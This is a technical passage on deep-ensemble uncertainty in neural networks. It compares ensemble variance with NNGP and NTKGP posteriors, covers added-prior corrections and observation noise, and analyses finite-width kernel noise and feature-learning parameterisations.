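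Linear models meet the condition. If f(x) = θ·x and the starting weights have standard deviation α, then Θ(x,x′) = x·x′ and K(x,x′) = α² x·x′. An ensemble of such models samples exactly from the posterior whose prior is the distribution of the starting weights. Young points out that this prior may not match anyone's beliefs. If a person's prior on the weights has standard deviation ν, the ensemble's variance is (α/ν)² times that person's posterior variance, and this factor can be arbitrarily large or small. Setting α = ν makes the two variances equal, but programmers usually choose α to make training work.

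A network with trainable hidden layers has a further problem that no choice of scale removes, because Θ includes the earlier layers' contribution, Θ − K, and K does not. For a bias-free ReLU network with one training point x₁ and a test input 60° away, conditioning a Gaussian process with kernel K on the target y gives a mean of 0.609y and a variance of 0.629. With kernel Θ, the mean is 0.471y and the variance is 1.556. The ensemble has the same mean as the Θ posterior, 0.471y, but its variance is 0.648, which is close to that of the K posterior.

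No prior fixed before seeing the data makes the ensemble a Bayesian posterior. Without training data, the ensemble has covariance K, so K would have to be the prior covariance. But the posterior that follows from K differs from the distribution of the trained ensemble.

### Training only the last layer

One fix is to train only the output layer and leave the hidden layers at their random initial values. The gradient then contains only output-layer entries, whose inner product is K. The NTK therefore equals the NNGP kernel, and each trained network is a draw from the NNGP posterior. This is an instance of sample-then-optimise, a general method of drawing a random function from the prior and fitting it to the data.

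The NNGP posterior has an independent justification. A standard normal prior on every weight of a very wide network gives a Gaussian process prior over functions with kernel K, so applying Bayes' rule to all the weights gives the NNGP posterior.

The drawback is that the hidden layers become fixed random feature extractors. In the NTK limit they would learn no features even if trained, but training them still affects how a correction at one input changes predictions at others. Fixing them is a greater drawback in networks of practical width, because learned features are much of the reason for using deep networks.

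### Adding the missing randomness

He and colleagues keep the training of all layers and change the starting function instead. Training moves the network with Θ, so the starting function should also have covariance Θ. An ordinary starting function has covariance K, which falls short by Θ − K. Each member of their ensemble therefore receives an extra random function with exactly that covariance:

1. Draw the starting weights θ₀ as usual.
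2. Draw a second, independent set of weights from the same distribution, and set its output-layer entries to zero. Call the result θ*.
3. Define δ(x) = ∇f(x,θ₀)·θ*. This function never changes.
4. Train the sum f(x,θ) + δ(x) on the data, starting from θ₀ and adjusting only θ.
5. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

For the ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, step 3 gives

δ(x) = √(2/n) Σⱼ vⱼ (w*ⱼ·x), summed over the hidden units j with wⱼ·x > 0,

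where vⱼ and wⱼ are the starting weights and w*ⱼ are the entries of θ* for unit j.

Given θ₀, δ is a sum of independent standard normal draws, each multiplied by one entry of the gradient. Its covariance between x and x′ is therefore the inner product of the gradients at those two points, restricted to the layers before the last. As the width grows, this inner product converges to Θ − K for every θ₀. The distribution of δ then no longer varies with θ₀, so δ is independent of f₀ in the limit, although both depend on θ₀. The sum f₀ + δ therefore has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ.

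Because δ contains no trainable weights, the gradient of the sum with respect to θ is the gradient of f alone. Training still moves the outputs with Θ, and the two kernels now agree. The trained member is a draw from the NTKGP posterior, with

mean = Q(x)Y

variance = Θ(x,x) − Θ(x,X)Θ(X,X)⁻¹Θ(X,x)

The mean is the same as for an ordinary ensemble, so the repair changes only the spread.

The extra computation is small. Evaluating δ at an input takes about as much computation as three ordinary evaluations of the network, and since δ is fixed, one can compute it once for each training example and store it. The number of trainable weights does not change. He and colleagues also describe a variant that trains the network's first-order expansion instead of the network itself. Its members are exact posterior draws at any width, but the prior covariance is each member's own random tangent kernel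 rather than Θ.

### Three variances in order

He and colleagues prove that at every input

NNGP variance ≤ ensemble variance ≤ NTKGP variance.

An ordinary trained network differs from the ensemble mean by f₀(x) − Q(x)f₀(X), which is the error from predicting the starting output at x from the starting outputs at X with the weights Q(x). The weights K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹ minimise the mean squared error, and that minimum is the NNGP variance. The ensemble uses different weights, so its variance cannot be lower. At 60° the ensemble's weight is 0.471 and the optimal weight is 0.609, so the ensemble variance of 0.648 exceeds the NNGP variance of 0.629 by (0.609 − 0.471)² = 0.019.

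For the other inequality, the added function contributes δ(x) − Q(x)δ(X) to the trained output. This term is independent of everything else, so its variance adds to that of the ordinary ensemble. The function δ has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.333 between inputs 60° apart. The term's variance is therefore 1 + 0.222 − 2 × 0.471 × 0.333 = 0.908, which raises the ensemble variance from 0.648 to 1.556.

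| Angle from x₁ | NNGP posterior | Ordinary ensemble | NTKGP posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.165 |
| 30° | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.716 |
| 60° | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |
| 120° | 0.988 | 1.007 | 1.998 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from scale, since the variance before training is 2 under Θ and 1 under K. But a gap remains after dividing by these variances. The ordinary ensemble keeps 65% of its initial variance at 60° and 3% at 10°, while the NTKGP posterior keeps 78% and 8%. This remaining gap comes from the pointed peak of Θ. Very close to x₁, the ensemble variance grows like φ², while the NTKGP variance grows like 2φ/π, which is much larger for small φ. One degree from the training point, the standard deviation is 0.018 for the ensemble and 0.108 for the NTKGP posterior.

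Whether ordinary ensembles are overconfident therefore depends on the comparison. They have slightly more variance than the posterior of a wide Bayesian network with the same initial weights, and far less than the NTKGP posterior. Both posteriors follow correctly from Bayes' rule, but with different priors. Neither prior was chosen because someone expects the true function to look like a draw from it. He et al. accept that nobody can say in general when the larger variance is better, because every model is misspecified in practice. They recommend the larger variance when one suspects overconfidence, for example because the test data may differ from the training data.

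### Observation noise

So far every network passes exactly through its targets. If the targets carry observation noise of variance τ², a posterior should leave some uncertainty even at the training inputs. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to get this by optimisation alone in linear models. For a standard normal prior on the weights, draw θ̃ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance τ² to each target to get ỹᵢ, and minimise

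Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + τ²‖θ − θ̃‖².

The minimiser is an exact draw from the posterior. A model with a single weight, one example at x = 1 and τ² = 1 shows why both sources of randomness are necessary. The minimiser is (ỹ + θ̃)/2. Both ỹ and θ̃ have variance 1, so its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the correct posterior variance. Without the noise in the target, or with the same θ̃ for every member, the variance would be 1/4.

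Osband and colleagues also reformulate the method so that each member is the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable one, with a penalty on the size of the trainable weights. In a linear model the two versions are equivalent. In deep networks they found the fixed-function version clearly better for reinforcement learning. They suggest that, with this version, the initial weights no longer have to both express the prior and be a good starting point for training.

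A wide network is linear in its weights close to θ₀, so the recipe applies to it if the penalty pulls the weights towards θ₀. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, work out the size of the penalty. They minimise the average squared error plus a penalty β:

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ,θ))² + β‖θ − θ₀‖²

Multiplying by N turns this into a sum of squared errors with a penalty of Nβ. Replacing the network by its first-order expansion makes it an ordinary ridge regression, whose solution is

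f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X)(Θ(X,X) + NβI)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X)).

In the Gaussian process formulas, this penalty corresponds to observation noise of variance τ² = Nβ, so a fixed β implies more noise as the dataset grows. With β = 0.001, the variance is 0.128 for 128 examples and 50 for 50,000. To keep it constant, β must be proportional to 1/N.

The same paper shows how to obtain the posterior mean from one network, by adding the network's starting outputs f₀(X) to the targets before training and subtracting f₀(x) from its predictions afterwards. The starting function then cancels, leaving Θ(x,X)(Θ(X,X) + NβI)⁻¹Y, with no randomness from the initialisation in the limit. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also estimate the posterior covariance, using a few additional trained networks. These derivations assume that the penalised network stays close to its first-order expansion throughout training. *A Gaussian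 Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) proves this for wide networks and extends the shift to any prior mean.

Noise in the targets and a penalty do not repair the mismatch between K and Θ. Write Q_τ(x) = Θ(x,X)(Θ(X,X) + τ²I)⁻¹. He and colleagues show that wide networks trained with both, but without δ, have variance

K(x,x) − 2Q_τ(x)K(X,x) + Q_τ(x)(K(X,X) + τ²I)Q_τ(x)ᵀ,

which still combines the two kernels. Adding δ gives the NTKGP posterior with noise, Θ(x,x) − Q_τ(x)Θ(X,x). The ordering of the three variances also survives. With τ² = 0.5 in the one-point example, the variances at the training input itself are 0.333 for the NNGP posterior, 0.360 for noisy targets and a penalty, and 0.400 with δ as well. At 60° they are 0.753, 0.754 and 1.645.

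He and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a one-dimensional regression problem. The data were 20 points from y = x sin x plus noise of standard deviation 0.1, in two clusters with no data between them. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units with erf activations, for which both kernels have closed forms. The mean and 95% intervals of the networks with δ closely followed the exact NTKGP posterior. Networks with noisy targets and a penalty but no δ had a similar mean and narrower intervals. Ordinary ensembles and the exact NNGP posterior were also more confident than the NTKGP posterior, and away from the clusters they were too confident about the true function.

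The test is good evidence that a width of 512 is enough for the theory to hold on 20 points. It is weaker evidence that the NTKGP variance is the right size, because the result depends on how far x sin x happens to stray between the clusters. On larger problems, the networks with δ did better than ordinary ensembles in several tests with shifted data and slightly worse on some in-distribution data. The scale of the prior also needs tuning on these problems, because δ is untrainable and has to match the scale of the targets.

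### Bayesian readings of the ordinary ensemble

Most practitioners train ordinary ensembles, without δ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still classes these as non-Bayesian, though it calls them the "de facto gold standard" for uncertainty in deep learning. It adds that their advantage over other methods shrinks once each network's own probabilities are well calibrated. Several authors have argued that classing them as non-Bayesian is wrong.

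A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior probability, but in practice one can evaluate only a few. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that these few need not be random draws from the posterior. Two settings that fit the data well but compute nearly the same function are redundant, so it is better to pick settings that fit well and compute different functions. Independent training runs provide this variety because they tend to end in separate regions of low loss.

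One test of this idea compared three methods on a small regression problem with gaps in the data. The reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes close to the exact posterior, run with 200 chains. An ensemble of 50 networks gave a similar spread of predictions in the gaps, while variational inference, which fitted a simple distribution around one solution, was far too confident there. Adding networks quickly brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but drawing more samples barely helped the variational method.

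The NTK limit allows an exact version of this comparison, because the posterior of a wide Bayesian network is the NNGP posterior. In the one-point example, the ensemble variance is within about 3% of the posterior variance at every angle in the table. The means agree less well. At 60°, the ensemble predicts 0.471y and the posterior predicts 0.609y, and adding more networks does not close that gap. The example therefore supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim better for the variance than for the mean. Their explanation, which relies on separate regions of low loss, does not apply in the limit, where squared error is convex in the weights and the solutions form one connected valley. The networks differ because they reach the valley at different points.

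*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) makes the stronger claim that averaging an ensemble of fully trained networks is exact Bayesian averaging, with a prior chosen from the data. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that makes the data most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best choice puts all its mass on weights that fit the data as well as possible. These weights all make the data equally probable, so the posterior equals the prior. The ensemble is a prior of this kind, so its average is also the average over the posterior.

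The proof is correct, but it gives little support to σ² as a measure of uncertainty. Any collection of best-fitting networks satisfies the theorem, including M copies of one network, which have zero variance everywhere. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem offers no way to choose between these priors, and that the priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. Such a prior already contains the answer, so it doesn't help someone decide how much to trust a prediction.

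The answer changes if the prior is fixed in advance. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes training as the movement of a probability distribution over weights, which makes the problem convex. As Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues summarise the result, ensembles are Bayesian only if their members are trained jointly, with an explicit term that pushes them apart. Wild and colleagues propose such ensembles and prove that they converge. The networks of He and colleagues need no interaction, because in the NTK limit each one is a posterior draw on its own.

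### Randomness in training and randomness in the data

In frequentist statistics, by contrast, uncertainty is how much the prediction would vary if one repeated the whole procedure, including the data collection. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) notes that established ensemble methods give well-founded estimates of this variation for small models, but that recent experiments cast doubt on whether the same intuitions hold for models with more weights than examples.

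One frequentist statement about σ² is exact and needs neither a prior nor a wide network. Let g be the true function, f a trained network and f̄ the mean over infinitely many initialisations, all for one fixed training set. Then

average of (f(x) − g(x))² = σ²(x) + (f̄(x) − g(x))².

The expected squared error of a single network at x is the squared error of the infinite ensemble plus σ²(x), the variance across networks. Averaging many networks removes this variance but leaves the ensemble's own error, which σ² does not include. Using σ² as the uncertainty of the ensemble's mean therefore assumes that the two terms are large at the same inputs. This is often reasonable, since a lack of nearby data contributes to both.

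The ensemble can fail to match a Bayesian posterior when the targets are noisy. Suppose the single target in the one-point example has noise of variance 0.5. Over repeated draws of that target, the ensemble's mean at x would have variance 0.5q², where q is the weight Q(x).

| Angle from x₁ | Ensemble variance σ² | Variance of the mean over new targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.500 |
| 30° | 0.230 | 0.321 |
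| 60° | 0.648 | 0.111 |
| 90° | 0.924 | 0.013 |

The two columns change in opposite directions. At the training input, the networks agree perfectly on a target that would differ if the data were collected again. Osband and colleagues add this missing variation by giving each network its own noisy targets, but their method requires knowing the noise level and does not account for the variation that different training inputs would cause.

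In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) call the two parts procedural and data uncertainty, and argue that deep ensembles capture only the procedural part. To measure both, they drew 20 datasets from a known function with known noise and trained 10 networks on each. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks on one dataset gave a clearly smaller variance than the full set of 200. Ensembles that resample the training data also fell short, though one would expect them to capture both parts. Their resamples can contain only examples from the original dataset.

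Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that ensembles capture only the randomness of training, but argue that this is most of what matters. For classifiers, they measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the model's weights. In an ensemble, this is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. They gave the training examples random weights to imitate collecting new data. They made 25 reweighted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained 25 networks on each, which let them separate the part of the epistemic uncertainty due to random seeds from the part due to the data.

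| Dataset | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The ensemble's estimate also ranked test inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The seed part was larger than the data part on all four datasets. By these ratios, an ensemble misses about 12% of the total on CIFAR-10 and about half on the skin lesions, where data are scarcest and epistemic uncertainty should matter most.

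Jain and Bates take this as a theoretical justification for ensembles, since they also prove that the sum of the two parts approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. But the proof gives less support than it appears to, because it assumes that the model can represent the truth, that only one setting of the weights does so, and that training finds the best fit. Under those assumptions every random seed leads to the same network, so the seed part is zero and the data part is the whole estimate. The experiments show the opposite pattern, so they lie outside the conditions of the theorem. Jain and Bates describe the assumptions as tenuous for deep networks.

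Their suggestion that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data also needs care. A bigger ensemble brings the average prediction closer to f̄, because the seed-related part of its squared error is σ²(x)/M, but it doesn't change the distance between f̄ and the truth.

### Errors that all the networks share

That distance also includes any systematic error in the model, which all the networks share and which repeating the whole experiment would not reveal. Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with a function that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple but noisy on the right. Their regularised networks smoothed over the oscillations and agreed with one another, so the ensemble variance was low where the predictions were poor. Each network also learned a noise variance, which absorbed the errors. Better modelling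 or more data would have helped a great deal on the left, but someone reading the output would conclude that the data there were noisy and that more of them would not help.

An extreme example is the bias-free ReLU network, whose ensemble variance is zero along the ray through x₁. If the true function is constant along that ray, every member is wrong by 9y at 10x₁. The NTKGP posterior also has zero variance there. Bayes' rule distributes belief only among the functions that the prior allows, and Wilson and Izmailov say that Bayesian averaging in general assumes that one of the available hypotheses is correct.

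In fairness to ensembles, this limitation applies to every method that measures the spread of a set of models. Jiménez and colleagues argue that no such estimate can be complete, because the error of the models' average depends on the truth, which the models do not have access to. One alternative is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors on data the first has not seen. This can detect systematic errors, but it requires held-out data, and the second model makes errors of its own.

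They recommend checking for systematic error separately, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove. The identity above shows that σ² is a lower bound on the average squared error of a single network at any scale of initialisation, because a network with larger starting outputs makes larger errors away from the data. But σ² is not a lower bound on the error of the ensemble's mean, because the scale of the network's output changes σ² but not the mean. Anyone who uses the averaged prediction, as most users of ensembles do, therefore has to set the scale of σ² from errors on held-out data.

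## What changes when the networks have finite width

In the NTK limit all networks share the same tangent kernel Θ, so the members of an ensemble differ only in their starting functions f₀. In a network of finite width n, the tangent kernel also depends on the random starting weights, so two networks that start from almost the same function and train on the same data can still extend their corrections to other inputs differently. Kobayashi and colleagues call these two sources of disagreement functional noise and kernel noise, and calculate how much each adds to the ensemble variance. Kernel noise disappears as the width grows. Functional noise remains under the NTK parameterisation, but it also disappears if one scales the output so that the hidden layers learn features.

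### A kernel that differs between networks

The bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer shows how large the variation is. Let zⱼ = wⱼ·x and z′ⱼ = wⱼ·x′ be the values that hidden unit j receives from two inputs, and call the unit active at x if zⱼ is positive. For inputs of length one at an angle φ, the tangent kernel of a single untrained network is

Θ₀(x,x′) = (2/n) Σⱼ (zⱼz′ⱼ + vⱼ² cos φ), summed over the units active at both inputs.

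At initialisation, the tangent kernel of a network of width n has an average over initialisations of Θ(x,x′) at every width, and its variance is proportional to 1/n. At a training input x₁, the average is 2 and the variance is 12/n, so the standard deviation is 17% of the average at a width of 100 and 1.7% at a width of 10,000.

Suppose that each network follows its first-order expansion exactly, so that Θ₀ stays fixed during training. The derivation for infinite width still holds, with Θ₀ in place of Θ:

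f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Q₀(x)(Y − f₀(X)), with Q₀(x) = Θ₀(x,X)Θ₀(X,X)⁻¹

The targets therefore contribute to the disagreement, through the term Q₀(x)Y.

### Why the exact variance is undefined

The formula inverts Θ₀(X,X), which is singular or nearly singular for a few networks. With one training input, the matrix is the single number Θ₀(x₁,x₁). If no hidden unit is active at x₁, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, this number is zero and training cannot change the output at x₁. If exactly one unit is active, the number is (2/n)(z² + v²), which can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the average of Q₀(x)² over such networks is infinite. So the trained output has no finite variance at any finite width.

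At a width of 100, about one network in 10²⁸ has a single active unit, so nobody will ever train one. The delta method, a standard tool in statistics, gives a variance that ignores such cases. It replaces a function of random quantities by its first-order expansion around their average, and takes the variance of the expansion. Here the expansion is

Q₀(x) ≈ Q(x) + D(x), with D(x) = [Θ₀(x,X) − Q(x)Θ₀(X,X)] Θ(X,X)⁻¹

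D(x) is linear in Θ₀ and the only matrix it inverts is the fixed one, so its variance is finite.

For networks with one hidden layer, Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the kernel-noise part of the output, multiplied by √n, converges in distribution to a variable whose variance is exactly the delta-method value. They also prove that the sample variance of a fixed number of networks converges in distribution to the sample variance of the same number of draws from that limit. The sample variance of an ensemble of ordinary size therefore estimates the delta-method value, even though the exact variance does not exist.

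### Four contributions to the variance

With this expansion, the trained output is approximately

f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)) + D(x)(Y − f₀(X)),

and its variance has four parts:

- Vᵃ(x), the functional noise, is the infinite-width formula for σ²(x) with the average kernels of width-n networks in place of K and Θ. It tends to σ²(x) as n grows.
- Vᶜ(x) = Var(D(x)Y), the kernel noise, is approximately the variance of an ensemble whose members all start from the zero function.
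- Vⁱ(x) = Var(D(x)f₀(X)) is the interaction between the two. It arises because networks with different kernels correct different starting errors.
- Vᶜᵒʳ(x) is a covariance between the functional noise and the effect of the random kernel. Unlike the other parts, it can be negative.

Vᶜ, Vⁱ and Vᶜᵒʳ shrink in proportion to 1/n, and the error of the whole approximation shrinks as 1/n².

The proof covers one hidden layer, where Θ₀ is an average of n independent terms and the central limit theorem applies. The argument for deeper networks is informal. It assumes that the squared distance between Θ₀ and its average shrinks as 1/n, and that the noise in Θ₀ is uncorrelated with f₀. The proof for one hidden layer makes the stronger assumption that the noise and f₀ are independent. In real networks they have zero covariance, because reversing the sign of every output weight reverses the sign of f₀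 and leaves Θ₀ unchanged. But they are not independent, because both come from the same weights, and large output weights tend to increase both Θ₀ and the size of f₀.

The averages used to compute these terms have closed forms for the ReLU. For one training point with target y, they give the following values at width 100.

| Angle from x₁ | Functional noise Vᵃ | Kernel noise Vᶜ, y = 1 | Kernel noise Vᶜ, y = 10 |
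|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.230 | 0.003 | 0.317 |
| 60° | 0.648 | 0.004 | 0.438 |
| 90° | 0.924 | 0.002 | 0.199 |
| 120° | 1.007 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Vⁱ does not depend on the target. In this example, Vⁱ equals the kernel noise for y = 1 because the initial output at x₁ has variance 1. Vᶜᵒʳ is about −0.0002 at 60°.

Vᶜ grows with the square of the target, so the width needed for the infinite-width formula to hold depends on the units of the data. At a width of 10,000 and a target of 1 metre, Vᶜ at 60° is 0.00004. Recording the same target as 1,000 millimetres raises Vᶜ to 44, which is 68 times Vᵃ. Very close to x₁, kernel noise grows in proportion to the angle, whereas Vᵃ grows with the square of the angle, so kernel noise dominates in a small region around each training input. For y = 1 and a width of 100, that region extends about a quarter of a degree.

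Kobayashi and colleagues plotted the terms for 300 networks of width 512, trained on points arranged in a star in a plane. The functional noise increased with distance from the data, the kernel noise varied with the angle to the data, and the interaction depended on both distance and angle.

An ensemble stopped before convergence has some kernel noise even at its training inputs. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) derives how this noise evolves when the features stay fixed and the starting function is zero. With one training input, the error at time t is y·e^(−ηΘ₀t), where Θ₀ is the kernel at x₁, and a small change δ in Θ₀ changes this error by −ηt·y·e^(−ηΘt)·δ. In the ReLU example, the variance at x₁ is therefore 12y²(ηt)²e^(−4ηt)/n, which starts at zero, peaks at 0.41y²/n when ηt = ½ and returns to zero at convergence. In a test with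 500 ReLU networks of width 100 and ten random training points, the measured variance closely followed the general version of this formula.

### Testing the decomposition

To check how the terms scale, Kobayashi and colleagues computed the variance of ensembles of 100 linearised networks, each trained with squared error to separate two classes using 100 images. They used fully connected networks for MNIST and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with one, two or four hidden layers. They kept the datasets small because they had to invert a separate kernel matrix for each network. In every experiment, Vᶜ and Vⁱ fell as 1/n and the remainder fell as 1/n², including at depths that the proof does not cover. The kernel terms still contributed noticeably at fairly large widths.

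These plots confirm the formula under its own assumption, because each simulated network took its starting function and its kernel from separate draws of the weights. The same group also tested networks whose function and kernel share their weights. They trained ensembles of ten convolutional networks with 256 channels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and isolated each source of noise. To remove the functional noise, they subtracted each network's starting function. To remove the kernel noise, they gave all linearised members the average kernel. For networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, they instead started all members from the same weights, subtracted the shared starting function and added the output of a different untrained network to each.

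| Ensemble | Variance, linearised networks | Variance, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.400 | 0.442 |
| Functional noise only | 1.277 | 1.316 |
| Kernel noise only | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| Interaction only | 0.443 | 0.505 |

If the variances added, the ordinary linearised ensemble would have a variance of 1.83, more than four times the measured 0.400, so the covariances must be large and negative. This is probably because a network's starting output is a weighted sum of its own gradients, with the output weights as the coefficients, so the network's own kernel can undo more of the starting function than an average kernel can. With 1,000 images and only 256 channels, the kernel also varies too much for a first-order expansion to be reliable.

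The variance from functional noise alone, which tends to the infinite-width formula, was about three times that of the ordinary ensemble. Fully connected networks of width 1,024 trained on 50,000 MNIST digits showed a similar pattern, with a variance of 0.08 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.22 with functional noise only. A practitioner who applies the infinite-width formula to networks of this size could considerably overestimate how much the ensemble members disagree.

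### Whether the kernel terms survive ordinary training

The decomposition describes linearised networks, but in a real network the kernel also moves during training. If this movement changed the variance by much more than 1/n, the terms Vᶜ and Vⁱ would be irrelevant in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that it does not for activations with a bounded and smoothly varying derivative, provided the kernel moves by at most order 1/n during training. A trained network then differs from its linearised version by order 1/n, and for one hidden layer the change in the ensemble variance is at most of the same order as the kernel terms. Since these non-linear effects may be as large as the kernel terms, extending the expansion to order 1/n² would be pointless for real networks.

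The condition is an assumption, since the proven bound on the movement of the kernel is only 1/√n, which is too weak to guarantee it. Measurements favour the faster 1/n rate. For networks trained on 500 MNIST digits, increasing the width from 512 to 4,096 reduced the relative change of the kernel from 0.221 to 0.037 with one hidden layer and from 0.350 to 0.070 with two. These are reductions by factors of 6.0 and 5.0, compared with 8 under a 1/n law and 2.8 under a 1/√n law.

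They also tested the conclusion directly by dividing the difference in variance between linearised and ordinary networks by Vᶜ + Vⁱ. On subsets of 100 images, this ratio stayed bounded as the width grew, for fully connected and convolutional networks of several depths. In the CIFAR-10 table above, ordinary training changed each variance by 3% to 14%. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random subset of the data at each step, gave nearly the same results as full gradient descent on 1,000 MNIST digits.

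### Scaling the output so that features are learned

Everything so far concerns the NTK parameterisation, which multiplies the sum over hidden units by 1/√n. The mean-field parameterisation multiplies it by 1/n:

f(x) = (1/(γn)) Σⱼ vⱼ ρ(zⱼ(x))

The learning rate grows in proportion to γ²n, so the output changes at a speed that does not depend on width. The constant γ controls how far the features move, and a very small γ recovers the kernel regime.

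The change of scale affects both sources of noise. The starting output is now a sum of n random terms of size 1/n, so its standard deviation is of order 1/√n and f₀ tends to zero. Because every unit contributes only 1/n, the units have to change by amounts that do not shrink with width to fit targets of ordinary size, so the hidden layers learn features. The tangent kernel also changes during training, but in the limit it changes in the same way in every network. Each hidden unit starts as an independent random draw and then changes in response to the training errors, which are the same for all units. The output is an average over the units, so its randomness vanishes as their number grows, by the law of large numbers.

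Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this kind of limit to deep networks. They considered all parameterisations in which the scale of each layer's weights, the variance of the starting weights and the learning rate are powers of the width. They proved that if training is stable and changes the function, the infinite-width limit either learns features in the last hidden layer or follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. In every feature-learning limit, the starting function is identically zero. Their maximal-update parameterisation (μP) lets each layer change as much as it can without the outputs diverging. With a single hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field parameterisation. The NTK parameterisation has a kernel limit, as does PyTorch's default parameterisation when its learning rate shrinks with width. The theorems assume that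 training time does not grow with width.

In a feature-learning limit, all members of an ensemble become the same function, so the ensemble variance is zero everywhere, even far from the data. In the NTK limit, with the same single training point, the variance is 0.924 at an input orthogonal to that point. The difference comes entirely from how the output is scaled. Young reports a similar effect in linear models, where the disagreement falls below the epistemic uncertainty whenever the training objective has a single best solution, because all members reach that solution however little data there is.

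At width n, the variance at an input x is approximately f(x)/n for a fixed function f, so the ratio between the variances at two inputs approaches a constant as the networks widen. An ensemble can therefore rank inputs by uncertainty even when its variance is small, provided that other randomness, such as the order of the training examples, does not obscure the differences between inputs.

### Fluctuations around the feature-learning limit

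Bordelon and Pehlevan calculated this function with methods from statistical physics, which they describe as less rigorous than a formal proof. The calculation matched the variance in simulations of 1,000 tanh networks of width 256 trained on one point. At a test point 60° away, the variance rose during training and then levelled off, at a lower level when γ was larger. Stronger feature learning reduced the disagreement at a given width, probably because the networks ended up with more similar kernels. But in deeper linear networks, it produced larger temporary peaks in the variance of the training error.

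Finite-width effects also depend on the training set size N. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the variance of the training error grows as N/n, and the leading-order calculation fails once N is comparable to n. Most networks in practical use have far more training examples than hidden units per layer, so the 1/n law is unreliable for them.

They also trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. The wider networks disagreed less at equal training accuracy, but more after an equal number of training steps because they learned faster. Differences in training progress can affect any comparison of disagreement between models of different sizes. Increasing γ reduced the variance of the outputs at a width of 64 and barely changed the accuracy.

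Narrow networks also share a systematic error, which averaging does not remove. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that the average prediction differs from the infinite-width one by order 1/n, the same order as the variance. In transformers, the architecture of most language models, n is the length of the vector that represents each token. In simulations, *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) found that networks of different widths agree closely with the infinite-width prediction under μP, but not under the NTK parameterisation. One would expect this if the random starting function is the main reason for the differences.

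### Disagreement in larger image classifiers

No theorem covers the networks that engineers usually train, which use cross-entropy and large datasets, so the effect of size on their disagreement has to be measured. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement as the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network. On MNIST, disagreement fell as the networks widened, although they had expected it to rise because larger models can fit the same data in more ways. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where they had expected a peak. In that region, it was even lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

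Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, repeated the MNIST experiment and found the same decline at nearly constant accuracy. Kirsch proposes that this happens because a wide network acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. Averaging m independent networks divides their variance by m, so ensemble members that are themselves averages disagree less. To demonstrate this, Kirsch averaged 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in groups of 2, 3, 4 and up to 12, and the disagreement between groups shrank steadily as the groups grew.

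*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* proves a similar result for simpler networks, which train only their output layer and have more weights than examples. An infinite ensemble of these networks makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The paper describes ensemble variance as the expected difference between a member and a larger model. On this reading, the variance measures the effect of making a network wider, not the effect of training it on more data.

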